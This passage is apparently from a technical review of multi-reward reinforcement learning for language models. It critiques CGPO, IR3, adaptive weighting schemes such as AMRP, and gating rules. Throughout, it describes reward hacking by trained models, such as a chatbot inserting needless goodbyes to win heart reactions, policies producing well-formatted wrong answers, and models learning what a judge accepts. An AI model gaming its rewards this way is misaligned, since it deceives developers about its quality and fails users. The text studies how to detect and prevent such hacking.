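CRPG and CRRAFT beat PPO on most tests, although the paper claims they did on all. PPO beat CRRAFT on four-shot MBPP and on engagement (0.81 to 0.72). The abstract reports that CGPO gained 7.4 points over PPO on AlpacaEval-2, but the results show a gain of 1.1 for CRPG and 18.4 for CRRAFT. CRPG and CRRAFT used the same judges and reward models, so the choice of optimiser and its settings mattered a great deal.

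Separating the tasks did not remove the conflict between safety and helpfulness either. CRPG refused the fewest harmless requests but gave the most unsafe answers, and CODPO did the reverse.

The most striking result is PPO's collapse on zero-shot coding, which Xu and colleagues call severe reward hacking. But the PPO-trained model still solved 66% of HumanEval and 62% of MBPP when given four examples, so it could still program. Without examples, it may have stopped presenting its programs in a form that the tests could run. The paper's examples of hacking are answers that the reward model ranks wrongly, not PPO's failed programs, so they don't show why those programs failed.

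The comparison with PPO is also uneven. PPO trained on one reward model fitted to all the preference data, while CGPO's judges could check responses against correct answers and unit tests. A fairer baseline would have trained PPO on a weighted sum of rewards that included those checks, like the one in *CorrGRPO* that always scored a passing program above a failing one. The experiment therefore shows that checking correctness helps, but not that a veto works better than adding a reward for correctness.

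Xu and colleagues provide better evidence from a test that removed all the judges from CRPG and kept everything else the same. Zero-shot coding scores then began to fall after about 180 steps, much as they had under PPO, and the gains in maths and four-shot coding were smaller. The calibrated reward and the separate tasks therefore couldn't prevent the collapse by themselves. However, the published comparison covers only maths and coding, where the judges can check answers against known solutions or tests, so it doesn't measure how much the factuality, safety and refusal judges contributed.

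Judges didn't prevent every decline. In another run, CRPG started from a model already trained for 14,000 steps with direct preference optimisation. The model's scores on MATH and four-shot coding fell late in training, although both skills had exact judges. Xu and colleagues suspect that the long earlier training had left the model less able to explore.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

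A theorem in *The Perfect Blend* states that CRPG approaches the best policy that satisfies the constraints, and that the probability of violating them shrinks towards zero as training continues. The theorem assumes that the policy with the highest average R_cr satisfies every constraint with probability 1.

That assumption can fail for a real network. Suppose a model can reliably produce cautious answers, which always pass and earn a reward of 0.3, or bold answers, which pass half the time and earn 0.8 when they do. If the model can't tell in advance which bold answers will pass, they average 0.4, so the best policy available to it breaks the constraint half the time. An unrestricted policy could choose only the bold answers that pass.

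The theorem also assumes that every answer the judges approve really belongs to Σ. It refers to "a few mild assumptions" without listing them, and the paper gives no proof. The theorem covers the basic update, without the KL factor or the subtraction of the batch average that CRPG uses in practice.

### When a judge is wrong

Real judges sometimes pass bad answers and fail good ones. CGPO's maths and coding judges reject correct solutions if the final answer or program isn't in the required format. Xu and colleagues accept these errors because the rejections teach the model to follow formatting instructions.

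Approving a bad answer is more dangerous. In the nonsense example, suppose the judge misses one nonsense answer in ten. The nine it catches get an advantage of about −0.52, but the one it misses keeps its calibrated reward of 0.95 and gets an advantage of +0.44. Training then moves the policy towards the kinds of nonsense that the judge misses. A judge that caught 90% of the original model's nonsense may therefore catch a much smaller share of what the policy produces later.

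The size of this problem depends partly on the information the judge is given. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* describes language-model judges as hard to calibrate, unstable and sensitive to their scoring rubrics. But *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025), which uses a judge to find the first mistake in a model's reasoning, found that weaker judges didn't significantly harm the results. It attributes this partly to giving the judge the reference answer. CGPO's factuality judge also has a reference answer, but its safety judge has only a list of forbidden content, so the finding is less reassuring about safety.

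### Failures that nobody foresaw

A judge can check only for failures that someone has thought of, and a later project at Meta shows how easily developers can miss one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used CRRAFT to train a Llama 3 70B chatbot on three tasks: helpfulness, safety and earning heart-emoji reactions from users. They describe no judges for this project. They fixed the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the heart reward, so they were again tuning task weights by hand.

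In live tests, a heart weight of 0.1 raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. But at the higher weight, the chatbot began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of messages containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one.

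The lower weight avoided visible hacking, and Han and colleagues consider such trials effective at limiting the problem. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A judge for needless goodbyes would be easy to write now, but nobody would have thought to include one before seeing the chatbot's answers.

### Rules about many answers

A judge that sees one answer at a time can't enforce a rule about a whole set of answers, such as "No more than half of the answers may be long." Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended CGPO to handle such a rule in *Think Smarter not Harder*. They wanted a model to try hard maths problems several times and take a vote, but solve easy ones in a single attempt.

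Their judges accept only answers that are correct and within the KL limit. For each batch, a solver chooses which accepted answers to train on. It favours long answers where they improve accuracy most, but keeps their share within a cap. Suppose the cap is 50%, every answer to an easy problem is correct, and long answers to a hard problem are correct more often than short ones. Plain CGPO might pick long answers to both problems, which breaks the cap, or short answers to both. The solver picks a short answer to the easy problem and a long one to the hard problem. Because it solves the constrained optimisation anew for each batch, this method needs no multiplier either.

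With a cap of 50%, the model averaged 2.16 attempts per answer, and its accuracy on 500 competition problems was 4.1 percentage points higher than that of Llama 3.1 8B. With a cap of 75%, it averaged 4.32 attempts and the gain was 5.7 points. The cap applies only to the answers used for training, so a lower cap doesn't always reduce the number of attempts the finished model makes. With a cap of 25%, the model averaged 2.24 attempts per answer, slightly more than with a cap of 50%.

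Both follow-up projects share authors with *The Perfect Blend*, so they show that Meta found CGPO useful but don't show that its results have been reproduced outside Meta. No independent test of the full method seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### Capping an inferred hacking reward

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start with a model that has already learned to hack and try to infer from its behaviour what it is being rewarded for. They then cap that part of the reward. This is again a constraint on an average, but they infer the constrained reward instead of writing a rule for it in advance.

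Beigi and colleagues infer the reward a model was trained on from how training changed its behaviour. They use the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which implies that answers training made more likely must have had higher rewards. This lets them recover the reward up to a constant for each prompt. For each prompt, they collect one answer from the trained model and four from the original model, then train a new reward network to identify the trained model's answer. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the inferred and actual rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89.

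The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses another network's internal activity through a small number of active features, to split each inferred reward score into a sum of feature contributions. Beigi and colleagues compare these contributions on 100 to 500 known examples of hacking with their usual values. They flag a feature if it raises the reward on the hacked examples and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual value. For a model that had learned to write long answers, they flagged 22 features, including restating points, adding needless caveats and padding lists.

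The flagged features make up the hacking reward R_hack, and the others make up the clean reward R_clean. One of IR3's four repair methods then retrains the model to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R_{\mathrm{clean}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_{\mathrm{hack}}] \le \varepsilon,$$

with a Lagrange multiplier. Another method subtracts R_hack with a fixed weight. The table compares them with ordinary PPO and with a stronger KL penalty on three kinds of hacking: a synthetic task with a known true reward, excessive length and excessive refusal.

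| Method | True reward | Gap between training and true reward | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 54.8% | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Fixed penalty on R_hack | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Ceiling on R_hack | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |

Both IR3 methods did far better than the KL penalty. They performed similarly to each other, as expected given the equivalence of multipliers and fixed weights, so most of the benefit came from identifying the hacking features.

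The developer still has to choose ε, which Beigi and colleagues typically set at 10% to 20% of the original average of R_hack. That percentage is hard to interpret because their definition of R_hack includes the constant left over from splitting the reward. If the flagged features contribute 2 on average and the constant is 1, the original average is 3 and a 20% ceiling is 0.6. No policy can meet that ceiling, because the flagged features can't contribute less than zero, so R_hack can't fall below 1. Removing the constant first would avoid this problem.

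Beigi and colleagues also report that the repaired models kept their capabilities within 3% of the original. But the general knowledge and maths scores they publish come from models trained on the whole inferred reward, before any repair, so those scores don't support the claim. Training a policy to lower R_hack also trains it against a detector, and a later section covers the risks of doing that.

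Using IR3 takes less foresight than using a judge, because nobody has to describe the hack as a rule. But someone still has to recognise the hack and collect examples. IR3 could have helped with the chatbot that kept saying goodbye only after Han and colleagues noticed the goodbyes.

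## Can the weights be adjusted from the course of training?

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 recalculate the weights during training from each reward's statistics, such as its current average, how much it varies between answers, or how fast it is rising. They don't need a threshold, as a Lagrange multiplier does, or examples of the hack, as IR3 does. This saves a lot of manual tuning, but none of these statistics measures whether a reward is sound.

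### Steering by preferences or by gradients

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues propose two methods. The first is for users who already have weights in mind. It keeps those weights and multiplies the whole weighted sum by a factor that depends on whether the latest model has extended the Pareto front. The measure is *hypervolume*, which for two rewards is the area of the region that the best models so far have reached or surpassed. A model scoring 0.8 and 0.6 covers an area of 0.48. If the next model scores 0.7 and 0.8, it adds 0.14. The factor is

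$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV),$$

where ΔHV is the added hypervolume, so here it is about 0.71. A model that adds nothing gets 0.5.

The method multiplies every reward by the same factor, so it changes how strongly training responds but not the balance between the rewards. Under GRPO as first designed, it has no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor. Lu and colleagues report mixed results for GRPO, with accuracy rising from 83.2% to 85.0% under one set of user weights and falling from 83.2% to 82.5% under another. Unless their version of GRPO omits the division, these differences are probably due to chance.

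The second method does change the balance. It computes a separate gradient for each reward, meaning the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise that reward fastest. If Jᵢ is the average of reward i, the update is

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{c I_i}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{c I_k}}, \qquad I_i = \|\nabla J_i\|^2 + \sum_{k\neq i} \nabla J_i \cdot \nabla J_k,$$

where c sets the speed. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the others. Lu and colleagues interpret a large gradient as a sign that the model still has much to learn. It can also mean that the reward is easy to raise. Suppose two rewards have equal weights and perpendicular gradients, one three times as long as the other. With c = 0.1, a single update moves the weights to 0.69 and 0.31 in favour of the easier reward.

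The gradient method was tested by training Qwen3-8B on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. With GRPO, the method averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens per answer over its Pareto-optimal checkpoints, while three fixed weightings had similar accuracy but used 831 to 861 tokens. However, one fixed-weight run from the hypervolume experiment, which used a different learning-rate schedule, reached 83.7% accuracy with 650 tokens, so the gain over fixed weights is unclear. The evidence for the gradient method is better with REINFORCE, a simpler training algorithm. There it reached 80.2% accuracy, and no fixed weighting in either experiment exceeded 79.8%.

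Computing the extra gradients also slows training. *SAW* timed the method on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters with two rewards and found that each training step took 159% to 189% longer. Lu and colleagues report that the method reached its best checkpoints about six steps sooner, out of roughly 70, which wouldn't make up for the slower steps.

### What does fast progress mean?

Rules that use only the reward scores need less computation. *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks* (Ichihara and Jinnai, 2025) introduces AW-GRPO, which fits a straight line to each reward's recent scores and reduces the weights of rewards that are rising quickly. If s_k is the slope for reward k, AW-GRPO multiplies that reward's weight by e^(−ηs_k), limits how large or small it can get, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, if ηs is 0.2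 for readability and −0.1 for accuracy, equal weights become 0.43 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy.

AW-GRPO was tested on the translation task later used for MO-GRPO, in which the readability score favours text that isn't Japanese. Plain GRPO again made the Sarashina model's translations more readable but less accurate. AW-GRPO kept the accuracy score at its starting value of 0.66 and raised readability from 0.70 to 0.80. GPT-4o-mini preferred AW-GRPO's translations to GRPO's 74.5% of the time. AW-GRPO's weights averaged 0.69 for accuracy and 0.31 for readability. The rule correctly reduced the readability weight here because the flawed reward was also the one that rose faster.

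A second test used advertisements written for CyberAgent, the company where Ichihara and Jinnai work. The model had to write five ads per prompt, with rewards for similarity to a human-written ad and for diversity. Plain GRPO failed to produce five ads for any of the 500 test prompts, while AW-GRPO failed on only about four. Ichihara and Jinnai attribute plain GRPO's failure to the diversity reward, which averages over however many ads the model writes. But simple rule checks that penalised badly formed output also fixed the problem for plain GRPO. With those checks, 50 of its 2,500 ads had the wrong length, compared with 34 for AW-GRPO. When the ads also had to contain given keywords, the counts were 75 and 72. On a text-simplification task where the two rewards didn't conflict, the methods performed almost identically.

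*DRBO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) offers two rules that can favor different rewards. The "inverse" rule gives more weight to rewards with low averages. The "delta" rule gives more weight to rewards whose averages are rising fastest, on the theory that these have the most potential. Both rules include a bonus for rewards that training has sampled less often. Suppose the running average for correctness has just risen by 0.01 and the one for citations by 0.03. With the published settings and without the bonus, the delta rule gives citations 88% of the weight. AW-GRPO would reduce the weight on citations in the same situation.

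Chen and colleagues tested both rules on answering questions with citations and on online shopping tasks. On the citation tasks, both rules did about as well as equal weights. Llama-3-8B averaged 48.7 on one benchmark with equal weights, 49.2 with the inverse rule and 47.7 with the delta rule. On the shopping tasks, training with the inverse rule raised the same model's score from 48.3 to 51.6, while training with equal weights lowered it to 45.9. But a model with 1 billion parameters scored 36.3 with the inverse rule, slightly below its score of 36.9 before training. It reached 39.3 only after they doubled the preset weight on one of the eight rewards, so choosing weights by hand still mattered.

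SAW's rule uses variation instead of progress. It makes each weight proportional to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean, on the grounds that a reward with little relative variation has little left to teach. For a reward that is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this ratio depends only on the success rate p:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

For a pass-or-fail reward, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 0.33 at a success rate of 90% and 3 at 10%. The rule therefore gives more weight to whichever reward the model earns less often, much as the inverse rule does. If the model never succeeds, the standard deviation is zero and the reward loses its weight. In SAW's tool-use runs, the correctness reward levelled off first, so the rule moved weight to the format reward. Test accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, and training took less than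 3% longer.

### How equal weights lost the answers

AMRP (adaptive multi-reward projection), which Yuan and colleagues published in September 2026, combines level, variation and progress. They designed it after a maths training run failed. In that run, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 10,000 problems, using three equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The format reward was 1 for a response consisting of a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped.

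Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The policy had switched to short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards.

Yuan and colleagues describe this as a trap that keeps the policy from finding better answers. Part of their explanation holds up well. GRPO can learn about accuracy from a group of eight answers only if some are right and some are wrong. If all problems were equally hard, the fall in accuracy would raise the share of groups with no correct answer from 9% to 47%.

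But on hard problems the short answers may earn more reward. Suppose a long attempt finishes in time 40% of the time and is correct 30% of the time, while a quick guess always finishes and is correct 9% of the time. An unfinished attempt earns neither the format nor the length reward. With equal weights, the long attempt averages 0.3 for accuracy and 0.8 for format and length, a total of 1.1, while the guess averages 0.09 + 2 = 2.09. Even a policy that explored perfectly would guess, unless accuracy had more than 5.7 times the weight of each other reward.

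### AMRP's three signals

AMRP keeps running estimates of each reward's mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ. With the maths settings, each new mean is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest batch's average, and the variance follows the same rule. Progress dᵢ is the change in the running mean since the previous step. If m̄ is the average of the running means over all K rewards, the three signals are

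$$S_i = \mathrm{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar m - m_i)\big), \quad V_i = 1 + \lambda\frac{s_i}{m_i + \epsilon}, \quad P_i = \mathrm{softplus}(-k_p d_i).$$

The function softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z) is always positive and increases with z. S is therefore large for a reward that lags behind the others (shortfall), V for one that varies a lot relative to its mean (volatility), and P for one that is stagnant or falling (progress). AMRP multiplies the signals and rescales the results so that the weights average 1:

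$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} S_j V_j P_j}.$$

Multiplying the signals gives a reward a very high weight only if more than one of them supports a high weight. A developer who wants to prioritize some rewards over others can also multiply each product by a fixed preference.

The following update uses the maths settings (k_s = k_p = 5, λ = 1, ε = 0.001) and illustrative numbers close to those in the failed run. The running means start at 0.26 for accuracy and 0.60 for both format and length. The next batch averages 0.09 for accuracy and 0.94 for both format and length. For simplicity, the example treats length as pass-or-fail.

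| Quantity | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| New running mean | 0.243 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Progress | −0.017 | +0.034 | +0.034 |
| Running standard deviation | 0.426 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| Shortfall signal S | 1.544 | 0.419 | 0.419 |
| Volatility signal V | 2.745 | 1.741 | 1.741 |
| Progress signal P | 0.737 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Product | 3.121 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| New weight | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

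Accuracy now counts seven times as much as format or length. A wrong answer that satisfies the other two rewards earns 0.67, and a correct answer that fails both earns 2.33. In the hard-problem example, the long attempt now averages 0.97 and the guess 0.88, so training now favors the long attempt.

Most of the change comes from S, which favours accuracy by a factor of 3.7. V contributes a factor of 1.6, and it is mostly a second measure of shortfall because these rewards are pass-or-fail. P contributes a factor of only 1.2, even though accuracy collapses in a single step in the example.

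### More correct answers, less tidy ones

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three sets of competition-style maths problems. The last column is the plain mean of the other three.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
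| DRBO, delta rule | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| DRBO, inverse rule | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP is the only method in the table that left the model more accurate than it was before training, but it did worse than equal weights by the plain mean. If the goal is to solve maths problems, AMRP is clearly better, because a well-formatted wrong answer is of little use. If another program has to read the answers, AMRP's 30% rate of format failures could be a serious problem. Such a program needs answers that are both correct and in the right format. The published averages only narrow the rate of such answers to between 31% and 61% for AMRP, and between 32% and 38% for equal weights.

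The comparison also leaves out a much heavier fixed weight on accuracy. The fixed weighting in the table gives accuracy only twice the weight of each of the other rewards, and it already recovered 8 points. A run with the weights fixed at their AMRP averages would show how much of the gain comes from adapting them.

These are single runs, and one of Yuan and colleagues' tests suggests how noisy they are. They started AMRP with weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 instead of equal weights. With the settings they used, AMRP recalculates the weights after every step, so the starting weights affect only the first step. Average accuracy still dropped from 60.7 to 57.4. Removing any one of the three signals lowered it to between 56.3 and 57.1, not much below 57.4, so those drops are weak evidence that all three signals are needed. Most of those drops come from AIME, where the test has only 30 different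 problems.

AMRP's advantage over equal weights is too large to be noise of this kind. Across 12 combinations of settings, its average accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 60.7, far above the 37.5 for equal weights. Its improvement over the untrained model is less certain, since two of the 12 combinations scored below that model's 55.9.

The size of the problem depends on the model and the algorithm. DeepSeek-Math-7B started at 8.5% accuracy and reached 15.9% with equal weights and 18.6% with AMRP. Its format scores were nearly the same under both. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GDPO, which standardises each reward separately, equal weights gave 52.5% and AMRP 57.2%. With PPO, the figures were 54.3% and 57.8%. Changing the algorithm prevented most of the collapse even with equal weights.

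In the citation experiments, one reward measured whether an answer was correct and the other whether its sources supported it. Equal weights tended to produce answers that cited the right document without answering the question. With AMRP instead of equal weights, Qwen3-4B's average correctness rose from 38.4 to 43.7 and its citation score from 63.7 to 74.6. Llama-3.1-8B's correctness rose from 37.4 to 65.7 and its citation score from 81.0 to 85.4.

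The reward model ArmoRM scored answers to open-ended questions on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These scores tend to rise together, so reweighting them has little to correct. AMRP raised their average from 78.9 to 79.5 for Qwen3-4B and from 81.0 to 81.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. ArmoRM supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so even these small gains may not reflect better answers.

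### When the lagging reward is the flawed one

Raising the weight of a lagging reward worked in the maths runs because that reward was a reliable measure of accuracy. It compared the final answer with a known solution, so the main way to earn more of it was to solve more problems. A reward can also lag because good answers don't score highly on it.

Suppose a coding model passes its tests 90% of the time, while a learned score for readable code averages 0.4. Real improvements in readability could raise that score to 0.5, but beyond that only tricks such as needless comments would help. If neither reward is changing and the readability score has a standard deviation of 0.1, AMRP with its maths settings gives the tests a weight of 0.30 and readability 1.70. At 0.5, the proxy point, readability still has a weight of 1.58. The weight doesn't fall when the score stagnates, so training keeps pushing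 for a higher score until the policy finds the tricks. The weight falls only once the tricks raise the average. A ceiling at 0.5 would discourage higher scores, but the developer would have to know where to set it.

Which reward counts as "lagging" also depends on how the developer scales the rewards. AMRP assumes comparable scales, and Yuan and colleagues put every reward between 0 and 1, but a shared range doesn't make 0.4 for readability worse than 0.9 for passing tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs prior knowledge of the scales when rewards differ greatly. Learned reward models have an arbitrary zero point, so adding a constant to one model's output can change which reward appears to be lagging.

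Rules based on speed have different weak points. The delta rule adds weight to a reward that rises quickly, as a hacked reward often does. The gradient method can also add weight to a hacked reward if the hack produces a large gradient or raises several rewards together. AW-GRPO reduces the weight in those cases, but it would also move weight from a sound reward that the model is learning quickly to a flawed one that has stalled.

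None of these experiments tested this directly by deliberately making the lagging reward faulty. The closest evidence may be an odd result in AMRP's citation experiments. On one of the two benchmarks, ELI5, correctness is the share of reference claims that a language model judges the answer to support. Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.7 before training, 14.8 with equal weights and 65.3 with AMRP, after training on only 800 questions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on the same benchmark, with older Llama models and a different training algorithm, no trained model scored above 19.1. The AMRP model may have learned to write much more complete answers, or it may have learned what the judge accepts. Because the same automatic check supplied both the reward and the test score, the scores don't show which happened. Yuan and colleagues warn that AMRP doesn't validate the rewards. Having people rate a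 few dozen of these answers would have taken little work and could have shown whether they had improved.

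## Should one reward take precedence over the others?

The adaptive rules in the previous section favour a reward based on how its scores behave, regardless of what it measures. A developer who already knows which reward matters most can build that priority into the aggregation rule. The mildest rules only limit how much a high score on one reward can offset a low score on another. Stricter ones rank the rewards in a fixed order, or grant one reward only when an answer has satisfied another.

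### From the mean to the minimum

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, standardise each reward separately, as GDPO does, but replace the mean of the results with a *soft minimum*. If Z_j is an answer's standardised score on reward j, and there are M rewards, the answer's advantage before batch scaling is

$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\right).$$

When k is close to zero, this is close to the mean. As k grows, it approaches the lowest score. For example, an answer that scores 0.5 on both of two rewards has the same mean, 0.5, as one that scores 2 and −1. The first answer's combined score is 0.5 for every k, while the second's is −0.36 at k = 1, −0.65 at k = 2 and −1 under the plain minimum.

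Montero and colleagues at Apple trained Qwen2.5 models to answer medical questions. A language model judged each answer against a checklist for that question, producing 5 to 17 rewards at a time. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 0.254 with the soft minimum and 0.207 with GDPO over five training runs. The two methods scored about the same on a set of 198 hard science questions.

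The value of k matters, but there is no reliable way to choose it yet. In single trial runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, raising k from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000. The plain minimum also finished at 0.000, and GDPO finished at 0.026. The large gap between the two similar schedules probably reflects unstable training more than the merits of either.

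The plain minimum also gives an unreliable judge more influence than the soft minimum does. When Montero and colleagues randomized the verdicts on one checklist item, that item's influence rose to 2.1 times an equal share under the plain minimum, compared with 1.2 times under the soft minimum. HealthBench scores didn't change detectably in either case. However, the errors were random, so the policy had no pattern to exploit.

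Neither rule gives any particular reward precedence. Both focus training on whichever reward has the lowest score, even if it measures something trivial. That makes sense for a medical checklist on which every item matters, but less sense for a developer who wants brevity only if it doesn't reduce correctness.

### Putting the rewards in order

A *lexicographic* rule ranks policies the way a dictionary ranks words, by the first letter and then by the next. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal as maximising the first reward, then maximising the second among the policies that do best on the first, and so on. If correctness comes first and the rule is applied strictly, a policy with average correctness of 0.900 and brevity of 0.2 ranks above one with correctness of 0.899 and brevity of 0.9. Few developers would agree with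 that ranking, so a practical version needs to tolerate small losses in the first reward.

It is easy to make mistakes when turning a priority order into one number per answer. *EvoIdeator* (2026) rewards research ideas using nine checklist items, five primary and four secondary. An idea that meets at least four primary items earns the number of primary items it meets. Any other idea earns the total number of items it meets. An idea that meets all nine earns 5, but one that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones earns 7. As printed, the formula rewards the model for failing two primary items. Counting each primary item as 5 and each secondary item as 1 would fix this, because all four secondary items together would count for less than one primary item.

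*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) trains a student model to learn from specialist models, one for each reward, instead of combining the rewards into a single score. For each answer the student writes, the method checks the rewards in order of priority and picks the specialist for the first one on which the answer falls short. It then removes any part of that specialist's correction that opposes a higher-priority specialist. On maths benchmarks, this worked better than the weak baseline of picking specialists at random.

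### Paying one reward only if another is met

A *gate* gives credit for an auxiliary reward only if the answer's primary reward passes a threshold. CGPO's judges are also gates, since an answer that fails a check loses its whole reward.

Liu and colleagues returned to the maths runs in which moderate cuts to the length weight had barely worked and added a gate that gave the length reward only for correct answers. The gate raised accuracy more than giving accuracy a larger weight did. Changing the weights also had more predictable effects with the gate in place.

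One reward can gate the others gradually, so that they count for more as it rises. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose answers earn an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's other rewards, such as those for citing evidence and keeping costs down, are multiplied by F1 · σ(F1), where σ is the sigmoid function. An answer with an F1 of 0 gets none of these other rewards, an answer with an F1 of 0.5 gets 31% of them, and an exact answer gets 73%. The book calls the effect "decisive", though this is a practitioner's account of one agent.

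### Why equal treatment favours the easier reward

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, give the most developed argument for a gate. Their model has two pass-or-fail rewards, such as correctness (primary) and brevity (auxiliary), and three ways to answer a prompt, two of them useful and one that earns no reward.

The first way is to guess. A guess is always short and is correct with probability η, the *compatibility* of the rewards. The second way is to work the problem out. A worked answer is correct and short with the same probability η. Otherwise it is long, and it is correct with probability ρ, the *primary success rate*. The table uses η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. The gate gives a reward of 1 for an answer that is correct and short, 0.5 for one that is only correct, and 0 for a wrong answer.

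| | Guess | Worked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Correct only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Short only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 |
| Expected average of the two rewards | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Expected minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expected reward with the gate | 0.10 | 0.505 |

Under the average, guessing wins even though worked answers are correct 91% of the time. A correct long answer and a wrong short one both earn 0.5, but the guess never misses its 0.5, while the worked answer sometimes earns nothing. The difference is

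$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big) = 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.045,$$

where f is the aggregation rule, with correctness listed first. The minimum doesn't distinguish between the two behaviours at all, because it gives no credit for correctness alone.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO follows this difference. They call an aggregation rule *symmetric* if swapping the two rewards never changes the result. Their theorem covers every symmetric rule that scores one satisfied reward higher than none and never scores two lower than one. Under any such rule, with η and ρ below 1, GRPO's average update eventually makes the policy guess every time, even if it starts out mostly working problems out. This can be slow; in one calculation with the values above, the policy first moved towards worked answers and then took about 10,000 updates to reach 99% guesses. The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO,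 which also ended up guessing in that calculation but kept giving worked answers when η was 0.2.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that guesses and worked answers are both correct and short equally often. If worked answers were both 30% of the time and guesses still only 10%, the average would favour working the problem out, by 0.615 to 0.55. The model shows only that equal treatment can favour the easier reward.

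Guessing is a failure only if the developer cares enough about correctness. If the true reward is a weighted sum of correctness and brevity, guessing is worse exactly when ρ times the weight on correctness exceeds the weight on brevity. When ρ is 0.9, a developer who values the two equally should prefer the guess.

### Why a small weight may not help

In the example, giving brevity a small weight favors the worked answer over the guess. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the worked answer gets a reward of 0.829 and the guess gets 0.19. But on hard prompts, GRPO can cancel the small weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group.

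Suppose that none of eight answers to a prompt is correct and two are short. With a brevity weight of w, the rewards are w for the two short answers and 0 for the other six. The mean is 0.25w and the standard deviation 0.433w, so each short answer gets an advantage of

$$\frac{w - 0.25w}{0.433w} \approx 1.73.$$

Here, a brevity weight of 0.001 pushes the policy towards short answers as strongly as a weight of 1. If one of the six long answers had been correct, weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity would have given that answer an advantage of 2.62 and each short answer an advantage of −0.13.

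Groups with no correct answer are common when accuracy is low, as in the previous section's failed maths run.

GRPO without the division keeps the small weight small, so in the two-reward model the policy converges to worked answers whenever the ratio of the brevity weight to the correctness weight is below ρ. But no single positive brevity weight works for every prompt, because ρ is close to zero on the hardest ones.

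### Trust-Anchored Gating

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), first chooses one reward as the *anchor* and then pays for the others only when an answer satisfies it. If R* is the anchor and the others have gating weights λ_k, the combined reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{TAG}} = R^{*}\,\frac{1+\sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1+\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

With one auxiliary reward and λ = 1, this gives the values 0, 0.5 and 1 in the table. All eight rewards in a group with no correct answers are now zero, so the division has no differences to magnify.

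A second theorem states that with correctness as the anchor, GRPO's average update leads to worked answers from any starting point if ρ > 0 and η < 1. The theorem holds for every λ ≥ 0. Since λ = 0 is plain training on correctness, the theorem gives no reason to expect a gate to make answers shorter, and only experiments can show whether it does.

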